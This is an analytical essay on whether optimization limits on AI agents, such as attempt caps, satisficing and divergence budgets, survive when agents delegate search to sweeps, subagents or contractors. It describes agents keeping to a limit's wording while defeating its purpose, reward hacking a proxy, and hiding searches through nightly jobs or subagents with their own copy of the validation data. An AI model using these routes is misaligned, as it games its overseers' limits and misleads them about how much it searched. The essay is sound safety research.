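# Whether limits on an AI agent's optimization survive when it can call optimization tools

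## What an optimization limit is, and how an agent can delegate

An optimization limit is a rule that keeps an AI system from searching too hard for the result that scores best. AI safety researchers have proposed limits such as having the system stop once a result is good enough, having it pick at random among good actions, or penalizing it for the time it spends thinking. These proposals are mostly about a single system that makes its own choices. An AI agent in late 2026 can also delegate optimization, either by writing a program that makes the choices or by starting other AI systems and collecting what they find. A rule about the agent's own reasoning may not cover this delegated optimization.

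### Optimization and imperfect scores

To optimize is to pick, out of many options, one that scores highly on some measure. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, start from the simplest version:

$$a^* = \underset{a \in A}{\arg\max}\ f(a)$$

Here $A$ is the set of available actions, $f$ gives each action a score, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest score. Optimizing in this sense doesn't require thought, since a ten-line program does it by trying a thousand settings and keeping the best one. That program also exerts more optimization pressure (it selects more strongly) than one that tries ten, though researchers measure this pressure in several incompatible ways.

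People rarely have a formula for what they want, so they optimize a measurable score, called a proxy. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in a way that does not serve the purpose behind it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that had to identify defects. A revision of the system's prompt, its standing instructions, raised the share of its explanations that a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Definitions differ on whether a case like this counts as reward hacking. The formal definition in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) requires the true objective to get worse, while Wahi also counts cases where it merely fails to improve.

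This can happen without anyone intending it. Wahi points out that an optimizer does not need to understand the flaw in its evaluator, because keeping whatever scores well is enough to find the flaw and concentrate on it.

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart's remark that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Demski and Garrabrant describe four ways this can happen. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a better team than one who picks at random, but a worse one than the players' height would suggest, because height and skill correlate only loosely (regressional). Harder selection can leave the range in which the correlation held (extremal). If the correlation is not causal, changing the measure does not change the goal, just as carrying an umbrella does not bring rain (causal). And a large enough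 space of options may contain some that actively game the measure (adversarial).

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured how stronger optimization can reduce accuracy in a simple setting. They had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each question, then selected the answer that scored highest on a reward model, a second model that predicts how good an answer is. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose to a peak of 79.3% as candidates were added, then fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. Their explanation is that the reward model judges typical answers reasonably well, but a large pool also contains odd answers, some of which score highly for reasons unrelated to correctness.

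Weak selection can hide the problem. Suppose one candidate in a thousand exploits a flaw in the scorer and thereby outscores every candidate that doesn't. The top scorer among ten candidates is then an exploit about 1% of the time. That rises to about 63% with 1,000 candidates and more than 99% with 5,000.

An imperfect proxy does not always do harm, though. Wahi notes that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant ranks every option correctly, so no amount of selection will hurt. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, the true reward changes direction at most once as best-of-n selection, the method in the experiment above, gets stronger. It may only rise or only fall. If it rises and then falls, the turning point is called the "hacking threshold", and the best policy is to stop there. But finding the threshold requires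 measuring the true reward, and proxies are used because the true reward is hard to measure.

So anyone who sets a limit is partly guessing, and a limit that is too tight causes its own problems. Yu and colleagues criticize an earlier method that keeps the selected answers close to the model's usual ones, because it discards better answers just for looking unusual.

### One pink car

To illustrate the purpose of a limit, writers usually imagine asking a very capable AI to paint one car pink. *Mild optimization*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, uses "mild optimization" for the behaviour people would want here, which is that the AI paints the car and stops. It does not go on to fill galaxies with pink cars or work on the twentieth decimal place of its score.

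Capping an AI's score does not limit how hard it optimizes. Suppose an AI gets one point if at least one car is pink and zero otherwise, so a second pink car earns nothing. Because the AI can't be certain of success, it still prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance, and it can always take another precaution, such as adding a spare car or a guard for the spare. An AI that accepts any plan above a set threshold (a satisficer) avoids this problem but has others.

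Even in this thought experiment, people want the limit to cover more than the AI itself. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, requires that the AI not improve itself or take control of more resources than the painting needs. It also requires an abort button that, if the AI has begun to build nanomachines, switches them off too. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* applies the limit to processes inside the system as well. A goal with a natural end is not enough if a subprocess, such as one that saves memory, keeps improving "as far as possible".

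The hardest case in LessWrong's entry is an AI that gets a car painted by building a second AI and letting it optimize without restraint. The first AI does hardly any work itself, but the entry says this must not count as mild optimization.

### Low impact and bounded optimality

A limit on optimization is different from a limit on side effects, though the two are easy to confuse. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) looks for the second kind, a way to ensure that a powerful AI will not modify the world extensively even if its goal is dangerous. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes the aim as achieving something while doing as little else as possible.

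Low impact and mild optimization are separate properties, and an AI can have either without the other. An AI told to disturb nothing but the car might optimize very hard to reduce all other disturbance to exactly zero, and a search that intense could exploit any small flaw in the measure of "disturbance". An AI that barely optimizes could still find an easy plan that happens to be catastrophic. LessWrong's entry recommends both properties together for this reason. The difference matters in practice when an agent can delegate, because a thousand training runs on rented computers have very little effect on the outside world, so a low-impact rule might well allow them all.

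Bounded optimality sounds even more like a limit, and is further from being one. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, begin from the observation that perfectly rational agents cannot exist for any but trivial problems, since choosing takes computation and computation takes time. They propose a different ideal, an agent that behaves as well as possible given its computational resources. If $L_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V(l)$ is how well program $l$ performs on that machine in its environment, the bounded-optimal program is

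$$l^* = \underset{l \in L_M}{\arg\max}\ V(l)$$

This is the same arg max as before, applied to programs. The agent optimizes as much as its hardware allows. If the processor is replaced with a faster one, the new bounded-optimal program will optimize up to the new hardware limit, whereas a limit on optimization pressure is supposed to hold after the upgrade. If the machine includes access to a computing cluster, a bounded-optimal agent uses the cluster wherever that improves its performance.

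### What a coding agent can hand off

LessWrong's entry describes the trick with the second AI as hard to demonstrate in current machine-learning algorithms, but with coding agents, simpler versions of it are no longer hard to demonstrate.

Willison, in *What is agentic engineering?*, accepts the definition of an agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Software sends the user's request and a list of tools to a large language model. When the model requests a tool, the software runs it and feeds the result back. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, has a tool that executes code, so it can run what it writes, look at the outcome and try again. Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, calls these agents "brute force tools" for solving coding problems. An agent that can run code can already delegate optimization by running code that optimizes.

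The simplest way for an agent to delegate optimization is to run a sweep, an automated run over many settings of a program or model that keeps the best-scoring one. The cloud-software company SkyPilot gave Claude Code 16 graphics processors and had it work on autoresearch, a system by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly edits and tests the code that trains a small language model. The agent submitted about 910 experiments over eight hours. It ran grids of 10 to 13 experiments at once, whereas on a single processor it could only test one change at a time.

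An agent can also call a search program, which uses the scores so far to decide what to try next. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) describes an agent that consults a Bayesian optimizer, a program that fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to estimate which settings are most worth trying next. The paper argues that language models are unreliable at direct computation and do better when they delegate it to precise tools. A good search program may need far fewer trials than a grid search to reach the same score, so a count of trials can understate how much optimization it does.

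The agent can also delegate to a subagent, a second AI system that it starts, instructs or trains. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, where the main agent sends the subagent a message describing its job. The subagent works on the same files, keeps its own conversation and reports back when it finishes. In *SwarmResearch* (2026), the lead agent can launch "explorers", which each try one new idea, and "optimizers", which improve the best solution so far in small steps. An agent might also train other models. Fortune (2026) quotes Karpathy's forecast of a "swarm of agents" that tune smaller models together and apply the most promising ideas to larger ones. Demski and Garrabrant wrote in 2019 that much practical optimization works by finding something that can do the searching itself.

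All this is already ordinary practice. In July 2026, to use less of an allowance for Fable, one of Anthropic's more expensive models, Willison (2026) gave Claude Code a one-sentence instruction to pick a suitable cheaper model for every coding task and run it in a subagent. Claude Code saved the instruction to a memory file, with a note that design and other judgement-heavy work should stay with the main model. Willison reported that the arrangement seemed to be working well. Anthropic's documentation page for Claude Code, *Run agents in parallel*, lists a command that splits one large change among 5 to 30 subagents, as well as scripts that run many subagents and check their results against each other.

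The products have some restrictions. According to Lyu and colleagues, Codex forbids subagents until the user permits them, although here too a single sentence is enough to give permission. In the tests behind Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), a lead agent could run at most five subagents at once, and those could not start their own. Rules like these control how many subagents run, but not how hard each one searches.

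The number of subagents and their cost are also poor guides to how much delegation changes the result. On randomly drawn tasks, Lyu and colleagues found that an agent with subagents scored only about 1 to 5 points higher on the hidden tests than an agent working alone, and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. Vals AI's teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, but the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of four comparisons.

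### Five attempts and a thousand configurations

Suppose an engineer has a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories such as spam and ordinary mail. It gets 80% of the validation examples right, which are labelled cases that the engineer keeps out of training and uses to compare versions. The engineer asks a coding agent to raise validation accuracy to at least 85% in at most five attempts.

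The agent thinks briefly and writes one short script that trains 1,000 configurations of the classifier, varying its size, learning rate and other settings. The script scores each configuration on the validation examples and keeps the best one. The agent submits that classifier as its first attempt. It scores 86%, and the agent stops with four attempts unused.

Validation accuracy is a proxy for what the engineer wants, a classifier that gets new mail right, and the 86% may be weaker evidence of that than it looks. Suppose there are 1,000 validation examples and all 1,000 configurations are equally good, each right on 82% of new cases. Chance alone then gives each validation score a standard deviation of about 1.2 points ($\sqrt{0.82 \times 0.18 / 1000}$). A single configuration has a bit less than a 1% chance of reaching 85%, and the chance that at least one of five does is about 4%. Among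 1,000, at least one will almost certainly reach 85%, and the best will typically score close to 86%.

(The calculation treats the configurations' mistakes as independent. That exaggerates the luck, since classifiers with the same training data tend to trip over the same examples.)

In this version the engineer gets a somewhat better classifier, 82% instead of 80%, but badly overestimates how good it is. A cap of five would have been decent protection against the overestimate if it had applied to configurations.

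The agent kept to the wording of the limit, since it was allowed five attempts and used one. It also did little reasoning of its own. Arguably, sweeps are normal engineering, and an engineer who objects to them can say so. But the script compared 1,000 candidates on the validation examples, two hundred times the number in the rule. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on why the engineer set the limit. Submitting only once helps if a colleague has to review every submission by hand, but the sweep defeats the limit's purpose if the engineer wanted to save computing time or keep the validation score reliable.

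The disagreement is over whose activity the rule covers. An agent-relative limit applies to what this particular agent computes, can do or uses, while a total limit applies to a quantity summed over everything that works on the task. If the five-attempt rule is an agent-relative cap on submissions, the agent stayed well within it, but if it is a total cap on configurations scored, the script broke it on reaching the sixth.

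Other forms of delegation raise the same doubt. The agent might call a Bayesian optimizer that needs only sixty trials. Or it might start twenty subagents and allow each five attempts. No agent would then exceed five attempts, but a hundred submissions would still be tested on the validation examples.

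## How optimization pressure is measured, and whose search counts

The engineer and the agent need a unit of optimization before they can settle whether the sweep broke the five-attempt rule. Researchers use at least four: how rare the result is, how far behaviour has moved from its unoptimized form, how much computation was used, and how many candidates were scored. By all four measures, the 1,000-configuration sweep is well above five attempts and the agent's single submission is close to nothing. Choosing a unit therefore doesn't settle whether the sweep counts as the agent's.

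### Four ways to measure one sweep

A bit of selection measures how surprising a result would be if nobody had been optimizing. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks all possible outcomes by preference, finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one achieved, and takes a logarithm:

$$\text{bits} = \log_2 \frac{1}{\text{fraction of outcomes at least as good}}$$

Getting the second best of eight outcomes counts as 2 bits of optimization, because a quarter of the outcomes are at least that good and each bit halves this fraction. When some outcomes are more likely than others, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the fraction with the probability of doing at least that well under a "default distribution", which describes what happens without optimization.

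If the default for the engineer's classifier is one configuration drawn at random from the script's settings, a score of 85% counts as about 7 bits, because roughly one draw in 150 scores at least that high on the validation examples. The agent's submission scored 86%, which counts as about 11 bits. In general, the best of five random draws has a median of about 3 bits, and the best of 1,000 has a median of about 10.5.

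The number of bits depends on how outcomes are ranked. The sweep achieved 11 bits when configurations are ranked by validation score. But every configuration in the example is equally accurate on new mail, so the sweep selected only for luck in the validation scores. When configurations are ranked by accuracy on new mail, every possible outcome is at least as good as the one the agent found, so the sweep achieved 0 bits.

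Work on language models mostly uses a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a system's behaviour after optimization and its behaviour before:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability of output $y$ before optimization and $\pi(y)$ is its probability afterwards. The divergence is zero if optimization leaves these probabilities unchanged, and it grows as optimization makes previously rare outputs more likely. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

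For best-of-n selection the calculation is short. Give each possible output a number $u$ between 0 and 1 according to its rank, so that an ordinary draw is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of $n$ independent draws then has density $nu^{n-1}$, which bunches up towards 1. The divergence is the average of $\ln(nu^{n-1})$ under that density. Since the average of $\ln u$ is $-1/n$, the result is

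$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Five samples give a divergence of 1.61 − 0.80 = 0.81 nats, and 1,000 samples give 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats. Drawing 200 times as many samples therefore increases the divergence only about sevenfold.

Many papers treated this formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and a scorer that prefers 1. At most, best-of-n can answer 1 every time, which is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model. The formula gives 5.91 nats at $n = 1{,}000$ and keeps growing with $n$. It is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice, which is usually true of long text.

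The bound also requires independent draws. If the script's grid contains exactly 1,000 configurations and the script tries them all, it always picks the same one for a given set of validation scores. The resulting distribution is ln 1,000 = 6.91 nats from a uniform draw, about one nat above the bound. A search program that learns from its earlier trials also violates the independence assumption.

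The measured optimization pressure also depends on the choice of divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives bounds for several divergences besides KL. Swapping the two distributions in the KL formula changes the bound to $n - 1 - \ln n$, which is 2.4 nats for five samples and 992 for a thousand. By this measure, the sweep is about 400 times as strong as five attempts.

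Computation and evaluations are easier to define. Computation means the operations, processor-hours or money spent on all the work. An evaluation is one use of the scorer on one candidate. Searches often have to ration evaluations. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) describes selection as a process that picks among explicitly given possibilities and has to limit how much checking it does.

| Measure | Five attempts | 1,000-configuration sweep | The agent's one submission |
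|---|---|---|---|
| Bits of selection (median) | 3 | 10.5 | 1 |
| Divergence (bound for independent draws) | 0.81 nats | 5.91 nats | 0 nats |
| Computation | 5 training runs | 1,000 training runs | writing one short script |
| Evaluations | 5 | 1,000 | 1 |

The last column treats the submitted classifier as a single ordinary draw, which is how it looks to a rule that counts only submissions. (The 1 bit is no achievement. Half of all random draws do at least as well as the median draw.)

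### How much optimization a proxy can take

Divergence became the standard scale largely because of experiments on reward models. Measuring how real quality changes as a reward-model score rises would normally take a great many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They treated its scores as the truth (the "gold" reward), trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and then optimized against the proxies.

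They wrote $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and found that the gold reward followed two simple curves, one for best-of-n and one for reinforcement learning (RL), which changes the model itself by training:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, where it still predicted the gold reward well.

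On this scale, five independent samples reach $d = 0.90$ and 1,000 reach $d = 2.43$. If a proxy's curve peaks at $d = 1.5$, more sampling would still help after five samples, but 1,000 would go well past the peak.

The engineer's sweep fails in a milder way. Gao and colleagues show that if a proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the gain in proxy score from selection divides between the two in proportion to their variances. More selection then always raises the true reward a little, but by less than the proxy suggests. In the engineer's example, all of the gain is noise, so the result is no worse than a random pick. This kind of noise therefore can't explain a fall in the gold reward, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data.

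*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found similar curves for methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. The RL formula still fitted, with half the error of a quadratic curve, although the "gold" measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's output. The single turning point in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* can also be a low point, as in "reward grokking", where the true reward gets worse at first and then recovers.

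How far optimization can usefully go depends on how much the proxy has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a ceiling on the gain in true reward:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the permitted divergence, $M$ is the number of available human comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among responses, and $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Past a certain $K$, only more comparisons can raise the ceiling, and they raise it slowly. Squaring a large $M$ raises the ceiling by about 41%.

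Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. The peak gold reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, both for best-of-n and for an idealized version of RL. With the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted almost equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square-root form.

Fresh feedback helps, but with diminishing returns, as Wang and colleagues note in their survey. Gao's formula suggests a reason. If an RL run of fixed total length $d$ pauses to retrain the reward model, so that it has $k$ stages, the final reward rises by $\beta d \ln k$. Going from one stage to two then adds as much as going from two to four. (This assumes that the constants stay the same from stage to stage, which Gao and colleagues did not test.)

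A proxy's average accuracy can hide how well it scores the outputs that best-of-n selects. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, and that with a large $n$ only the very top of that order matters. With 64 samples, about half the winners come from the top 1% of outputs. With 1,000, by the same calculation, half come from the top 0.07%. Whether more samples help depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. If its errors follow a normal distribution and don't depend on true quality, more samples keep helping. If very large errors are common enough (a "heavy tail"), the winner's true quality eventually falls back to that of a random pick.

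They checked 65 combinations of task and reward model on public data. In six of them, all code-generation tasks, correct answers were rarer among the top-scoring eighth than in the whole pool. One reward model did best with two candidates and had lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by 32. Three others reduced correctness with as few as two candidates. Such failures were uncommon, but they were concentrated in the kind of work that coding agents do. Because each increase in $n$ selects from further up the ranking, a reward model that works well with 32 candidates won't necessarily work well with 1,000.

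### Where the measures disagree

Although Gao and colleagues used divergence throughout, they warn against using it to compare different methods. Best-of-n stays close to the original model, with divergence that grows with $\ln n$, while RL's divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In their experiments, RL needed far more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the output and to over-optimize it. A limit of 6 nats could therefore be loose for best-of-n and tight for RL.

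Divergence can overstate or understate optimization pressure. A model that learns to rephrase everything in ways that don't affect its score has a high divergence but has selected for nothing. A small, well-chosen change can alter behaviour a great deal at a low divergence. Gao and colleagues suggest using the proxy score instead, and the two methods did look more alike on that scale. But a limit on the proxy score is close to an instruction to stop at "good enough", which has its own problems.

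A general theory doesn't supply a common unit either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimizer by a power setting $k$. At $k = 0$ it changes nothing, and as $k$ grows it concentrates on the best states of the world. One optimizer that fits this definition multiplies the probability of each state by $e^{k \times \text{value}}$ and rescales, so a small $k$ has little effect. Another jumps straight to the best state at any $k$ above zero. Two optimizers with the same power, such as 0.01, can therefore differ greatly in how strongly they optimize.

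A more practical weakness of measuring optimization by computation is that algorithms improve. Suppose a better script abandons weak configurations early and finds the same winner with a fifth of the computation. The result is just as rare and its validation score just as inflated, but by this measure the agent has optimized 80% less. Computation can also overstate optimization. An agent that trains 1,000 configurations and submits the first one without looking at the others' scores has used a lot of computation but hasn't done any selection.

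Counting evaluations would detect the better script if the script still scored every configuration, but it misses differences in how a search uses its scores. Keeping the best of 1,000 random configurations takes 1,000 evaluations, and so does running ten rounds of 100 in which each round starts from the previous winners. Demski gives natural selection as an example of what repetition can add, and calls it much more powerful than a one-off filter.

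Measuring optimization in bits works sensibly in all these cases because it depends only on the result, but it requires a default distribution that everyone accepts. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that finding the right default is nearly the whole problem, because it amounts to already knowing which results are easy to get. Yudkowsky describes a related effect, in which a solution that seems obvious to a person gets little credit even if a random process would almost never produce it.

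Sorting is a good test of this measure. A list of 1,000 different numbers has 1,000! possible orders, only one of which is fully sorted. Measured against a random order, a sorting routine achieves more than 8,500 bits, compared with about 11 for the sweep, yet nobody worries about sorting. The number is high partly because a random order is a poor default. *How to measure optimisation power* also objects that the measure records how hard a result is to find, not how much better it is.

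Another commenter, on *Measuring Optimization Power*, separates power from effort. Power is measured in bits and can be seen from outside, in the results, whereas effort is measured in computation and evaluations and depends on the searcher and what each step requires. Dovetail, a research group that studies agents, instead uses "optimization power" to mean optimization per unit of time, so a slow sweep has less power than a fast one that finds the same winner.

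The engineer can avoid much of this by choosing a measure that fits the limit's purpose. A limit meant to keep the score reliable can count evaluations on the validation examples, which is crude but reasonable, and one meant to save money can count computation. With either measure, the engineer still has to decide whether the script's evaluations count as the agent's.

### Whose search it is

Yudkowsky touches on whose search counts in a remark about Deep Blue, IBM's chess program. Its programmers wrote it once, but it had to search again in every game. An agent that writes a script to run a sweep is like the programmers. If we count only the agent's own work, training a thousand classifiers counts as writing one short script.

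Four criteria seem natural for deciding whether a search belongs to an agent: whether the agent chose the score, whether it started the search, whether it uses the winning result, and whether the search would have happened without the agent. The table applies them to six things an agent might use while working on the classifier.

| What the agent uses | Agent chose the score | Agent started it | Agent uses the winner | Would not have run otherwise |
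|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting routine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compiler | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sweep | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subagent | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Previously trained model | No | No | Yes | No |
| Human contractor | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The sorting routine meets every criterion, though it's the most harmless item on the list. One way to exclude it is to ask first whether a tool searches at all. *Selection vs Control* quotes a definition under which an optimizer must search internally for options that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it runs no search; people did the optimizing when they designed it. A sorting routine doesn't search either, because it follows fixed steps.

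That test doesn't exclude the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions and may search for a faster version of them. The compiler's row is also identical to the sweep's. In both cases, the agent started the search, used the result, and was the reason it ran, but someone else chose the score. The compiler's developers chose what counts as fast code, and the engineer chose validation accuracy. Yet hardly anyone would want a five-attempt rule to cover compiling.

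Each criterion used alone has a loophole or an absurd consequence. If a search counts as the agent's only when the agent chose the score, the sweep counts as the engineer's, and almost no search that an agent runs for its user would count as the agent's.

Whether the agent started the search is a better sign, but this is easy to hide. The agent could leave the script in a folder that a nightly job runs, or ask the engineer to run it. A subagent could also start its own subagent. Anyone applying this criterion would have to trace the search back through the whole chain of people and programs that led to it.

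Counting every search whose winner the agent uses covers those cases but includes far too much. A processor, a programming language and a spam filter from the internet are all products of somebody's search, so counting all of that would put every agent over any sensible limit before it starts.

The last criterion works for a model that somebody trained last year, because the training would have happened without the agent and so doesn't count as the agent's. It fails when two agents on a team are both about to launch the same sweep. Whichever agent goes first, the other would have launched the sweep anyway, so under this criterion it counts as neither agent's.

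Using a previously trained model can also involve several searches. Suppose the agent downloads 50 ready-made spam filters and keeps the one with the best validation accuracy. The agent didn't do the 50 training runs, but picking the best of 50 is a selection of up to 2.9 nats, and by any ordinary standard the agent made that selection. If the chosen model then runs its own search while working, that is a further search, which the agent started.

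The human contractor is a hard case for a different reason. An agent with a budget could pay someone to improve the classifier; a commenter on Yudkowsky's post calls wealth "a way of outsourcing intelligence". If the contractor compares 1,000 configurations on the engineer's validation examples, the winning score is just as unreliable as if a script had compared them. But a contractor can ask what the limit was for, or refuse, and it would be strange to count everything a person thinks about on the job as optimization by an AI. Not counting people's work at all, though, would let an agent with money evade the limit.

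### Building an equally mild helper

LessWrong's entry on mild optimization focuses on how mild the helper is, rather than on who owns the search. Under its rule, building an unrestrained second AI doesn't count as mild, but building one as mild as the first is supposed to be could count.

The entry extends the idea to "daemons", optimizing processes that arise inside the AI or in its surroundings as a side effect. Their optimization should count against the AI's total, even if letting them arise took no effort. The entry also raises a concern about devices much simpler than a second AI. A thermostat forces part of the world to a particular temperature, and if thermostats don't count, an AI might cause a great deal of optimization without building anything that looks like an agent.

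For the classifier, the rule handles the sweep correctly. It also permits a subagent that makes at most five attempts, which seems reasonable as long as there is only one subagent.

Measuring each subagent separately can miss how much optimization the group does. Suppose the agent starts twenty subagents, each of which draws five configurations at random and returns its best, and the agent keeps the best of those. Each subagent stays within the agent's own limit, at no more than 0.81 nats, but the overall result is the best of 100 draws, which is up to 3.62 nats. Adding the subagents' figures overstates this, since 20 × 0.81 is 16.2. To measure the group's optimization, one has to consider the whole process, including the agent's final choice.

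Calling different helpers "equally mild" also requires a scale for comparing them, which the entry doesn't provide. A subagent that draws five samples and one that runs a short RL job could both come out at 0.8 nats, but Gao's results suggest that these shouldn't be treated as the same amount of optimization.

### Counting everything instead

None of the four criteria so far sorts all six cases correctly, and no combination of them can separate the compiler from the sweep. One could conclude that "the agent's optimization" is too vague to limit.

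A defender of limits can reply that the engineer never needed to know whose search it was. Suppose the limit is a total of five configurations scored on the validation examples. Sorting and compiling don't count toward it, because neither uses those examples. The sweep and the twenty subagents both exceed it, and the contractor's evaluations count like anyone else's. The previously trained model's training doesn't count unless somebody trained it on those same examples, but trying 50 ready-made filters counts as 50.

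The reply is a strong one, but it depends on the quantity. A total limit in bits would still stop the sorting routine, and a total limit on computation would still charge for compiling. Counting evaluations works here because the engineer wants to protect the validation score, and using the validation examples is what wears it out. (Limiting the information that the evaluator gives back is a refinement of the same idea.)

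A total limit also needs a rule for which evaluations count, and that rule should be based on the task instead of the agent. Suppose a colleague compared 300 configurations on the same validation examples last month, and the agent starts from the best one. If the limit is meant to keep the score reliable, those 300 should count, and they had used up the budget before the agent began. They shouldn't count if the limit is meant to control this month's computing bill. Either way, someone has to be able to see the evaluations, because a subagent with its own copy of the validation file can score any number of configurations without adding to the count.

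## Agents that stop at "good enough"

An alternative to counting an agent's evaluations is to build an agent that has no reason to run many of them. A satisficer is supposed to work this way, because it can stop searching once it finds a plan that is good enough. Whether it stays mild depends on what "good enough" means, and people use "satisficer" for two designs that behave quite differently.

### A threshold and a cap

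Let $U$ be the agent's utility, a number for how good an outcome is, and let $\mathbb{E}$ be the average over outcomes, weighted by their probability. A threshold satisficer accepts any plan for which $\mathbb{E}[U] \ge c$. A capped agent maximizes $\mathbb{E}[\min(U, c)]$, so any utility above $c$ counts as $c$.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, used an agent that makes paperclips and has a target of 9. The two designs judge the following plans differently. (The last one comes from a commenter.)

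| Plan | Expected paperclips (threshold 9) | Expected value capped at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine paperclips for certain | 9, acceptable | 9 |
| Ten paperclips with probability 90% | 9, acceptable | 8.1 |
| $10^{101}$ paperclips with probability $10^{-100}$ | 10, acceptable | $9 \times 10^{-100}$ |

The threshold satisficer accepts even the third plan, which will almost certainly produce nothing. The capped agent rejects it, as most people would, but it also turns down a 90% chance of ten paperclips if it can find a surer plan. Like the AI that keeps adding precautions around its pink car, it has a reason to go on optimizing as long as it can raise its chance of success.

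The engineer's 85% target shows the same difference. If the configurations' scores are independent, as assumed earlier, the best of roughly 100 configurations scores 85% on average, so a threshold satisficer can stop after a sweep of 100, but it can equally well run a sweep of a million. A capped agent that gets one point for reaching 85% and nothing otherwise prefers larger sweeps. A sweep of 1,000 misses the target about once in 800 tries and a sweep of 2,000 about once in 650,000, so the capped agent prefers 2,000 unless something penalizes the extra training.

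The threshold also doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent will choose. One commenter on Armstrong's post noted that the choice depends on the order in which the agent considers its options. Another thought that a sufficiently good selection rule might make a satisficer safe. Armstrong replied that writing "safe" into such a rule is probably as hard as writing a safe utility function.

### Why a satisficer may build a maximizer

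Armstrong's argument concerns the threshold version. It has four steps:

1. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches its threshold.
2. A maximizer of the same utility function does at least as well as a satisficer, because it always makes the choice with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't.
3. For an agent that can modify itself, becoming a maximizer may be simple.
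4. So if the satisficer has some complicated plan that reaches the threshold, it can also reach the threshold by becoming a maximizer and leaving the plan to that, which may be easier.

Armstrong concludes that, without "exceedingly well programmed criteria" against this, people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

The first step is just the definition. The second can fail, as Armstrong grants, in a world where others punish an agent for being a maximizer. A commenter suggested a broader exception, that a satisficer might make modest demands because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition. But a maximizer can also make modest demands whenever they serve its goal better, so this exception applies only if others react to the agent being a maximizer rather than to its actions.

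A more serious limitation is that the second step compares the two agents by $U$, which in practice is a proxy. If the agent hands its task to a harder search, the validation score will be at least as high, but accuracy on new mail might fall. This makes the conclusion more worrying, because the agent decides by the validation score and wouldn't notice the fall.

The third step was speculative in 2011, when nobody had a self-modifying AI, but it is routine for a coding agent. Once a script has trained 1,000 configurations, keeping the best takes one line of code, while stopping at the first to reach 85% takes an extra condition in the loop. LessWrong's entry on mild optimization makes the general point that an AI's reasoning has many steps where taking the top-ranked option is as easy as taking a random good one.

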